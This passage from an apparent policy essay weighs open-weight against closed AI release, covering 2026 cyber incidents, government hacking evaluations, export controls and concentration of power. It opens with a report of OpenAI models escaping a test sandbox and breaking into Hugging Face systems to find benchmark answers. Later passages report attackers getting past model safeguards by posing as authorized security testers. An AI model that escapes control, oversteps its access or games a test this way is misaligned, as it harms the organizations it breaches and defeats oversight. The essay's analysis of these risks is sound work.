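Between July 11 and 13, the OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment with their safeguards removed broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. The test was ExploitGym, and the models had inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers. According to OpenAI, an internal research model that it never intended to release did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

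Hugging Face did not know any of this at the time. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to pick out suspicious events, alerted staff, who then had to work out what the intruder had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that the record of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. Staff first sent the record to leading hosted models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because it was full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

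The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers. With its help, the staff reconstructed the timeline, listed the passwords and keys that the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the stolen credentials in the record were not sent to an outside company. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the summary of a later, fuller account, which adds that GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of the instructions that the intruder had encrypted. The only customer content the intruder had reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to the test.

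Willison thought the incident was the strongest argument yet that unequal access to models harms security. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, pointed out that if Washington had banned Chinese models, an American company would have lost the tool that worked. That is a fair warning about a sudden ban, but another open model of similar ability might have done as well, since Hugging Face needed a model it controlled, whether or not it was Chinese.

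GLM-5.2 was also weaker than the models it was investigating. Reading the traces of a break-in seems to take less skill than carrying one out. If that holds in other cases, defenders could get much of the benefit of openness from models some way behind the best closed ones, and the most dangerous models could stay closed for a while. But one investigation is weak evidence that it holds generally.

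The incident is no evidence that open models help defenders more than attackers. The break-in did not involve open-weight models, so the incident could only show their benefits. A fair comparison would also have to include any harm other people did with GLM-5.2 in the same weeks. Hugging Face drew a modest conclusion, advising companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. It also wrote that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

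A provider could also have avoided the refusals by lifting its filters for a verified investigator. OpenAI has since invited Hugging Face into a program that does this, according to Siddharth Yadav of the think tank ORF Middle East. But Hugging Face would still have had to send stolen credentials to an outside company. If it had chosen OpenAI, it would have sent the evidence to the company whose models had broken in, though neither company realized this until July 20.

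### Claude Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

Three months earlier, Anthropic had made the best-known attempt to give defenders stronger tools than attackers. It announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and, because of the model's hacking ability, offered it only to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing. In February, Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both went well beyond that trend.

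According to Yadav, Glasswing covers about 150 organizations, which Anthropic approves in consultation with the American government. They are security specialists and operators of critical infrastructure such as power and payments. OpenAI runs a similar program called Daybreak. These organizations are meant to find and repair flaws in widely used software before equally capable models reach everyone else.

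There are signs that AI tools are helping defenders. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites a report that Linux maintainers disclosed 442 flaws in three days in July 2026. AI tools probably found them, although nobody had confirmed this.

If members of these programs found the Linux flaws with closed models, defenders probably learned of them before attackers did, as safety advocates hope will happen during a period of restricted access. But we cannot tell from this case what would have happened if the same models had been open. Criminals might have found the flaws earlier, but so might volunteers.

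The head start on a flaw lasts only until its fix comes out, and then the owners of affected machines have to install it quickly. SiliconANGLE reports that in the React case, CrowdStrike investigated signs of attack at more than 80 victims in the first four days.

Glasswing's obvious weakness is that somebody has to choose its members. Hugging Face fitted neither category when the OpenAI models attacked it. Yadav argues that nobody can know who the next target will be, that a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta has no route onto the list, and that most countries should therefore build their defenses on open models. His argument is strong for investigating an attack, which each victim has to do for itself, but weaker for finding flaws, because one organization's work can protect everybody. Even a hospital that has never heard of Mythos benefits when a Glasswing member repairs Linux, provided it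 installs the update.

Restricted access seems to have kept Anthropic's strongest models out of most criminals' hands. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes notable cases of misuse that the company had detected, involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none involved Mythos-class models or Fable, which anyone can buy but has strict filters. Those filters may be keeping criminals out, but they also obstructed Hugging Face. The report can't cover misuse that Anthropic didn't notice.

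### What it costs to run a model that can hack

The announcement of Mythos Preview prompted new warnings that an open-weight equivalent would follow before anyone had repaired the world's software. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, replied with *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* in his newsletter, Interconnects. He wrote that people had also called open models extremely dangerous after GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that both scares had passed.

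Lambert's main argument was about the money and equipment an attacker would need. An attacker needs the weights, software that lets the model use tools, and the computers to run them. Lambert guessed that Mythos had about 8 trillion parameters, several times more than the largest open models of the time. He estimated that running a model of that size would take roughly a hundred Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day, and that it might still be slow. He stressed that these were rough estimates. He concluded that an open Mythos would strengthen the best attackers but would not be "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

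Cost is a real barrier for the teenager but a much smaller one for organized crime. Ten thousand dollars a day comes to $300,000 a month, and Uren cites the American Justice Department's estimate that a single hacking group, Scattered Spider, took more than $100 million in ransoms. An attacker also doesn't have to rent the whole system, since hosting companies divide the cost among many customers. Some attackers don't pay at all. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over models others have left exposed online and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

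Defenders also face the high cost. Few hospitals could spend $10,000 a day on a model, so if the strongest open models remain expensive, the defenders who can use them will mostly be large companies and governments. Lambert hoped that organizations could fine-tune open models near the level of Mythos to strengthen their own software. He also thought it untenable for the world to depend on a single private company to judge the security of essential systems.

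Lambert was franker than most supporters of open weights about where his argument might fail. He accepted that the danger of hacking was much more tangible than the dangers people had feared from GPT-4, and that hacking ability might be a "red line" beyond which publishing a text model becomes "morally grey". He thought this depended on two things that nobody had measured well: whether open models were keeping up in hacking specifically, and how much of the most important software people could repair during months of private access to Mythos. If open models were keeping up and the repairs were going badly, he was willing to consider regulating particular abilities. He opposed a general ban, which he expected would only move the best open models to another country.

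### Attacks that used open models

Hackers were using open models well before Mythos. VPN Central's *Threat Actors Use AI Tools for 30-Minute Domain Compromise in 2025*, drawing on CrowdStrike's research, describes malware called LAMEHUG that used Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 to gather information from infected computers. CrowdStrike links the malware to Fancy Bear, a Russian hacking group.

In February 2025, Uren predicted in *DeepSeek Is a Win for Chinese Hackers* that DeepSeek would give China's cyber spies an AI capability of their own. By August 2026, the prediction looked right. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 found that hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI to do routine work and develop malicious software. TeamT5's researchers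 could not always tell which model a group had used, but they said DeepSeek was popular because it was cheap and fairly capable, with few safeguards. They had not yet seen an attack using the stronger Kimi K3, which they thought was too expensive for hackers. That supports Lambert, though Moonshot had published K3's weights only weeks before.

The doubling does not measure how much open models contributed, because the groups might have stepped up their attacks anyway and some of them also used American tools. One group posed as an engineer running security tests and got Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to help it move through a Taiwanese company's systems.

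Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented a hacker based in Zhuhai, China, who had set up DeepSeek to find and attack targets with little supervision. In a session in May 2026, the system searched for vulnerable servers, gave up on one kind of software, chose another with more users, and found three machines running versions with known flaws. All its attacks failed because the targets happened to require a login, though Unit 42 thought they had failed only narrowly. Working by hand, the same hacker took data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 servers. OpenAI's safeguards had refused requests from an account that OpenAI believed belonged to the hacker, and the company then disabled the account.

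Misuse of open-weight models can also happen through hosted services. The hacker in Zhuhai reached DeepSeek through the company's own service, and LAMEHUG sent its prompts to a copy of Qwen hosted by Hugging Face. In both cases the host could in principle have refused. DeepSeek's loose safeguards mattered to the hacker, but he would have benefited from them even if the company had not published its weights.

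Closed models appear just as often in the records. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported on logs recovered by the security group Cisco Talos, in which hackers had used mostly closed models. In October, Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarized a WIRED report on attacks between May and August, including at least 15 compromises of health care organizations in Argentina. The four groups relied largely on Claude but also used DeepSeek. They often got past the safeguards by claiming to be doing authorized security testing, much as the group in Taiwan had. Two of the groups showed little technical skill and still broke into several targets, which is evidence against Lambert's view that such tools mainly strengthen the best attackers. Deepwatch found suspected state hackers using DeepSeek to plan an attack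 and Claude Code to carry it out.

An accelerationist could reasonably ask why anyone should restrict open models when criminals do so much with closed ones. But the share of attacks that use open models could be a good deal higher than in the documented cases, which are a skewed sample. Unit 42, Cisco Talos and CrowdStrike made their discoveries because hackers had accidentally left their files open to the internet, while Anthropic and OpenAI can find misuse by looking at their own customers. A careful hacker running an open model on a private computer would appear in neither kind of record.

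The lack of records also affects what governments can do after an attack. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. When a hacker uses a closed model, the provider may have a log of every request and can close the account, as OpenAI did.

### How well open models hack in government tests

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports its first public test of open models against closed ones, which bears on Lambert's question about whether open models keep up in hacking. The test covered GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it did about as well as a closed model released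 almost seven months earlier. AISI calls this lag a preparation time for defenders.

Open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. DeepSeek's safeguards occasionally blocked a task, but the testers got around this by asking again.

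In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the newer Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results for the simulated network:

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026, open) | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026, open) | 17 |
| Most capable American models (closed) | 28.5 |

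Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The test network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a way through, so K3's success rate there can't be taken as its success rate against real companies. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

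They also measured how well models turn a known flaw into a working attack, which determines how long owners have to install a fix. The test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and K3 in none. So in July the best open models had not yet made such attacks much faster, at least against a heavily defended program like Chrome. This may not last, since Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 overtook two leading closed models on a test involving known flaws.

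The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The scores therefore overstate the gap between K3 and what a criminal can get from a closed model. The overstatement is smaller if criminals can easily persuade closed models to ignore their safeguards, as the groups that CrowdStrike studied often did.

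These results partly answer Lambert. Open models are keeping up in hacking, with a shorter lag than the 6 to 18 months he had called a blessing. His other question, how much software defenders can repair in the meantime, is harder to answer. The Linux disclosures suggest that defenders are finding many flaws, but nobody knows how many serious ones remain or how many affected machines will ever be updated.

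## Whether one developer's restraint changes anything

The worked example in the safety case has only one developer, who either publishes a model at once or waits for tests. In reality, several companies publish weights, and the best open models were only months behind closed ones in the British tests. A developer who holds back a dangerous model may see a competitor publish an equivalent soon afterward.

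### The futility argument

Many supporters of open release conclude that restraint is futile, because a developer who withholds a model gives up its benefits and prevents nothing if a comparable one will appear anyway. Zuckerberg made this argument when he wrote that closing American models would keep them from American startups but not from China. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* applied it to hacking in June 2026. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just warned organizations to prepare for faster attacks. The newsletter took the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer thought they could limit offensive hacking abilities to well-meaning people.

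American export law briefly reflected the same reasoning. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the strongest models. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, the rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Requiring licenses for those closed models would have achieved nothing, because foreigners could download a better model for free. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

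The argument is strong enough to reverse the result of the invented example. There, publishing at once was worth 5, from a benefit of 10 and a 5% chance of a harm of 100. Waiting for tests was worth 7.6, from a 95% chance of a reduced benefit of 8. Suppose that when the developer holds back a dangerous model, there is a 0.8 probability that someone else publishes an equivalent one. There is then a 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 chance that the public gets the late benefit of 8 along with the harm of 100. Waiting is now worth 7.6 + 0.04 × (8 − 100) = 3.92, which is less than the 5 from publishing at once.

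Restraint lowers the expected harm from 5 to 4, but it also lowers the expected benefit from 10 to 7.92. Releasing and waiting are equally good when the probability that the rival releases is about 0.57, and waiting is better when it is lower.

The probability that a rival will publish an equivalent model depends on how many other developers hold back. Suppose each of five competitors has an independent 27.5% chance of publishing one. The chance that at least one does so is then 80%. If three of the five agreed to hold back as well, the chance would fall to 47%, and waiting would again be the better choice. So the futility argument can be wrong for four companies deciding together even when it is right for a company deciding alone.

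### How far behind the open models are

A developer's restraint also matters more if an equivalent model would take a long time to arrive. Several groups have therefore measured the open-closed gap, the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and in the best open one. *Open-weight models* collects the estimates that the research group Epoch AI has made since 2025. The most recent general figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka took each open model's score on a broad index and looked up when a public closed model had first reached it.

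| Measured by | Date | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

Mozilla calculated its figure from data on how long a task models can complete. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models could, and the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. A factor of 1.74 is 0.8 of a doubling, which takes 4.4 months.

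Estimates of the gap vary partly because people measure it on different days. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Epoch AI's figure of four months is an average over the first part of 2026, so it includes days when the gap was small and days when it was large.

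The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compares results on 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private tests. Developers can tune a model for public questions, or the questions can end up in its training data, so the private figure is probably the better estimate of the gap on unfamiliar work. The gap also varies by type of work. Mozilla found that Kimi K3 led the field in building web pages but clearly trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 in professional work graded by experts.

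All these figures are based on closed models that outsiders could test. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company that tests its own unreleased systems therefore gets more warning than the table suggests, and it can share that warning.

Forecasts that the gap would close have been too optimistic. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted the date in its title, but on that day Raschka found the best open model three months behind. The forecast was not wildly wrong, though. When Moonshot first offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted service in October, Willison reported that it trailed only one closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, on another widely used index.

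These measurements make the argument that restraint is futile much weaker for the developers with the most capable models. When Amazon published its Ergo model on December 1, anyone could already download K3.1 Pro, which scored higher, so withholding Ergo would have kept very little from an attacker. If Moonshot had withheld K3.1 Pro, the best open model might have been as much as 84 days further behind, which is the distance between K3.1 Pro and Ergo. If Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5.2, the highest-scoring public model, everyone would have its abilities about three months sooner, and its hacking abilities perhaps six or seven months sooner.

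### Chinese releases and the distillation dispute

The competitors in this argument are mostly Chinese laboratories, which had to catch up after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022 and ChatGPT appeared the following month. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many of them first built on Meta's open models. That weakens any claim that their models would have appeared regardless of what Meta did, although nobody knows how much later they would have appeared without Meta's models.

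DeepSeek's R1, published in January 2025, made Chinese open models famous. Epoch AI described it as rivaling OpenAI's o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost, and by Raschka's measure it was 130 days behind. On July 16, 2026, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that within a day K3 had displaced Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for web-page coding, a first for a Chinese model. Moonshot published the weights later that month, when K3 was 95 days behind.

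*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists five reasons, including international prestige, a wish to reduce American laboratories' income, and training costs lowered by distillation.

In distillation, a developer sends another company's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, without needing to see the other model's weights. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had done this through large numbers of fraudulent accounts. After K3 appeared, Fedasiuk's *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026) called for Washington to act.

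The best-known denial that Kimi rests on stolen material came from American companies. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 others signed the July letter against banning open weights, and CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* reports that they rejected the charge. They argued that every major laboratory uses distillation and that the law should deal with theft separately. The signatories were hardly neutral, since many of them sell chips or services to people who run open models, and they could not see how Moonshot had trained K3. Anthropic can see suspicious accounts on its own service, but it cannot tell from them how much a competitor gained from the answers.

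People who accuse Chinese laboratories of copying often want tighter control, and people who call control futile often dismiss the accusation. Both positions are consistent. If open models rely heavily on copying closed models' answers, their arrival is partly a result of what the leading companies sell. Those companies could then extend their lead by catching fraudulent accounts, or by offering their strongest models only to vetted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If Chinese laboratories would do nearly as well without copying, these measures would do little. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking ability largely through practice in environments it controlled.

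### Export controls in both countries

The United States has tried to slow Chinese laboratories by restricting their access to chips. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, the restrictions have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead so far, though Chinese companies are finding ways around them. CNAS noted that the Commerce Department issued a further rule in November 2026 on Chinese companies' remote access to chips. Just Security published the view that export controls can delay competitors but can no longer decide who leads, because developers everywhere build on published models.

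In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves, telling Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Khawam describes. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model without borders. An article in Lawfare treats the timing as deliberate. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so the order may have affected the model's release date and marketing but not its existence. Still, foreign customers who had just lost Fable 5 had a new reason to prefer weights that nobody could switch off.

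China may also stop supplying open models. President Xi Jinping praised open source in a speech the day after K3 appeared, but also called for monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. Earlier that month, according to CNAS, the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring public release. On October 16 the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers models deployed abroad that contain restricted technology, but exempts access through hosted services and anything already published. It would also simplify licensing for open-source exports.

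Observers read these signs differently. Two weeks before the draft, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that the strongest Chinese models would not stay freely downloadable. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was showing that it could stop open releases but had not yet done so. In August, Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that people had been predicting a crackdown since DeepSeek's success, yet the releases had continued. Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro's weights, on schedule 19 days after the draft, has supported his view so far.

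Chinese laboratories may close their models for financial reasons before the government forces them to. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites an April 2026 report that some had begun to keep their newest weights private because they could not afford to train expensive models and give them away. Ball expected free models to cause the same problem for American companies.

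If Beijing did stop these releases, the best open model would be American. By Raschka's figures, open models would then have been about six months behind closed models on December 3, instead of three months. Whether a dangerous model "will appear anyway" therefore depends heavily on a few companies and two governments, some of which are reconsidering open releases.

### What a delay can achieve

Even a rival who is certain to publish usually does so later. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explained why the delay matters in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She agreed with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that AI could soon make catastrophic attacks much easier, but rejected their plan to keep models capable of this from terrorists indefinitely.

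Toner expected a permanent barrier against dangerous AI to become more invasive and less effective over time, because the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, even as the cost of training the best model keeps rising. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of the leading models from a year earlier or less. Toner asked readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium.

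She also criticized supporters of open source who only show that a barrier will fail, because that does nothing about the attacks. She proposed treating the gap between open and closed models as an "adaptation buffer", in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Preparation might include helping power and water companies rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that society should also work to reduce the damage from AI that does spread.

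Toner's argument changes the result. Suppose the probability that a rival publishes is still 0.8, but the delay gives people time to prepare, which halves the harm to 50. Waiting is then worth 7.6 + 0.04 × (8 − 50) = 5.92, compared with 5 for publishing at once. Even if a rival were certain to publish, waiting would be better as long as preparation cut the harm below 60.

If nobody prepares, the harm stays at 100 and waiting is worth 3.92 again. Toner accepted this and wrote that using the window would take several large, urgent projects. An accelerationist can fairly ask for evidence of those projects before giving up months of benefit.

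In hacking, the Linux repairs suggest that defenders have used some of the time, but attackers are catching up. On October 29, 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. The developers could protect those users by shipping fixes faster, but holding back the next model would not protect them.

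The biological window is harder to use. Toner thought in 2025 that it had already opened for models that help novices make known pathogens. Open models have since caught up with the closed models of that time, so this window lasted roughly a year. Hong's laboratory trial suggests that those models gave novices limited practical help, so the short window is less alarming. But the broad vaccines and disease monitoring on Toner's list would take longer to build than the measured gaps between closed and open models, so work on them would have to begin before a dangerous model exists. For this reason, she wanted companies to forecast specific abilities as well as delay their release.

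Toner said the plan could fail outright if someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation far more capable, leaving no time to adapt, or if progress were so fast that several new threats arrived together. She also limited her argument to misuse, writing that society has long experience of adapting when bad people get better tools but none with machines more capable than itself. When she pressed people who favor a permanent barrier, she often found that they feared an AI takeover at least as much as terrorism and mainly wanted releases delayed by a year or two, which is close to what she wants.

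## Whether open weights spread power

Holding a model back for a year gives society time to prepare, but it also gives the company that built it nearly exclusive access for that year. People who make the monopoly argument worry more about this exclusive access and expect publishing the weights to prevent it. Whether publication can do so depends on what gives someone control of AI.

### What a free download changes

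Control of a leading AI system rests on much more than the weights.

| What control rests on | What a free download changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for training | Users need none for this model | Building the next one still takes a great many |
| Money | Users skip the training bill | Nobody has paid for a successor |
| Talent | Outsiders can learn by studying and retraining the model | The developer keeps its staff |
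| Data centers to run models | Users can pick a host or use their own machines | Someone still has to own the chips |
| Distribution | Any company can build a product on the model | Large firms keep their existing customers |

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a developer who publishes weights but keeps the data and computing power has "redistributed an artifact without redistributing the capacity to produce or contest it". This is right about producing a model but slightly overstated about contesting one, since anyone with modest means can retrain a published model to behave differently.

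Dario Amodei made a similar point in August 2026, after critics accused Anthropic of wanting regulation that would shut out its competitors. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Amodei said that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing, and that open models solve only part of the problem because they need that computing too. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, replied that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". Sacks was saying what he wants, and he didn't answer Amodei's point about computing.

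Suppose, using invented numbers, that one copy of a model needs eight chips. Once the developer publishes the weights, a small company that rents 80 chips can run ten copies that it controls, where before it had none. Ten may be plenty for checking contracts or writing software, but a government with 80,000 chips can run 10,000, a thousand times as many. Open weights therefore help small organizations most with work that needs only a few good copies. They help much less where the number of copies decides the outcome, as it would in watching a whole population or automating research.

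A government can also use published weights without the developer's permission. The developer of a closed model can refuse a customer, though Anthropic was penalized for doing so. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts how the company clashed with the Pentagon in early 2026 over the use of AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued.

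Open releases by some developers also do not restrain a developer that keeps its models secret. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that his greatest fear was an authoritarian government building stronger models than America's and using them for conquest or repression. He thought it did not matter whether such models had open weights, because the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given only to an army and a security service.

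### Three weeks without Fable 5

The best evidence for the monopoly argument is the American government's export-control order to Anthropic. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. On June 12, it received the order, which barred even its own foreign employees from using the models and led it to switch off both for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

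The concern came from a report by Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to point out software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. The order therefore took Fable 5 away from its customers while anyone could still download a free model that could do what had alarmed the government. Anthropic had an interest in finding this, but it named the models, so others could check.

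On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. During the same weeks, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) called this a licensing regime that Washington denied running, with rules that officials seemed to invent as they went.

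After the shutdown, foreign users saw the risk of depending on American AI. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, said in Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) that Europeans had always known they depended on American technology but had never been "on the side that actually has to face the kill switch". Within three days, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) proposed steps toward European autonomy. The British government began to assess what losing access to American models would cost.

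Dean Ball had anticipated this some months earlier. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, he told Nathan Lambert that officials abroad already feared an American president might switch off public services that ran on American closed models. He called open weights an "insurance policy" in a long fight between citizens, companies and governments over who controls AI. The description fits, since a company may prefer Fable 5 and still want a somewhat weaker model on its own server in case Fable 5 becomes unavailable.

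The consultancy Forrester was less impressed. In *Total Recall*, it pointed out that the order came so soon after the launch that most companies had not yet built Fable 5 into anything, and it warned that European and Chinese models are exposed to their own governments. Both points are fair, but the warning applies mainly to hosted models and future releases, because a government can stop a company from getting the next version of a model but cannot switch off a copy the company already has.

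The episode supports the monopoly argument better as a warning about government than as a warning about companies. Andreessen feared that AI companies would use regulation to form a cartel, but here the company objected and lost sales. The government held the power, which fits Andreessen's belief that only the state could create an AI cartel and Howard's fear of the officials who would decide who gets access.

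Companies that host models have power over what customers receive. When Fable 5 launched, the service passed a request to the weaker Opus 4.8 without telling the customer if its filters flagged suspected distillation. Researchers protested, and on June 11 Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Nobody can secretly replace a model that runs on the user's own machine, and outside researchers can run the same file repeatedly and examine its internal workings.

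Auditing open models also requires chips. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that without public computing power, the ability to audit these models falls back to "whoever owns the GPUs", the graphics chips that run them. A university can study a small open model thoroughly, but it may struggle even to load one with 2.8 trillion parameters.

### Prices and the number of suppliers

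In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Martin Alderson compares open models to generic drugs, which limit what makers of branded drugs can charge. He relies on the economic theory of "contestable markets", which holds that even a company with few competitors has to keep its prices down if others could easily enter the market. A free model makes entry easy because a new company can sell access to it without training its own.

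Customers do switch from closed models to open ones. Michael Frank, in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, cites Lindy, an AI assistant whose makers replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with DeepSeek V4 Flash to save money. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a finding that open models' share of one marketplace depends on their price and ability relative to closed models, as one would expect if customers see the two as substitutes.

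Use of open models has also become less concentrated among a few suppliers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's complete usage records to measure this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of market shares. A market with one supplier scores 1, and a market with four equal suppliers scores 0.25. The index fell steeply after 2022, especially in early 2024. But it covers only open models, so it cannot show whether closed companies' share of the whole market shrank.

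Prices for frontier models seem to respond more to competition from closed models than from open ones. In July 2026 Anthropic dropped a plan to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for it only by use. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, credited competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and, "maybe to a lesser extent", Kimi K3. Open models have made ordinary AI work cheaper, but they have not stopped the leading companies from growing or taken away the customers who pay most for the best models. By August, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg story that Kahn summarized.

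### The few firms that publish frontier models

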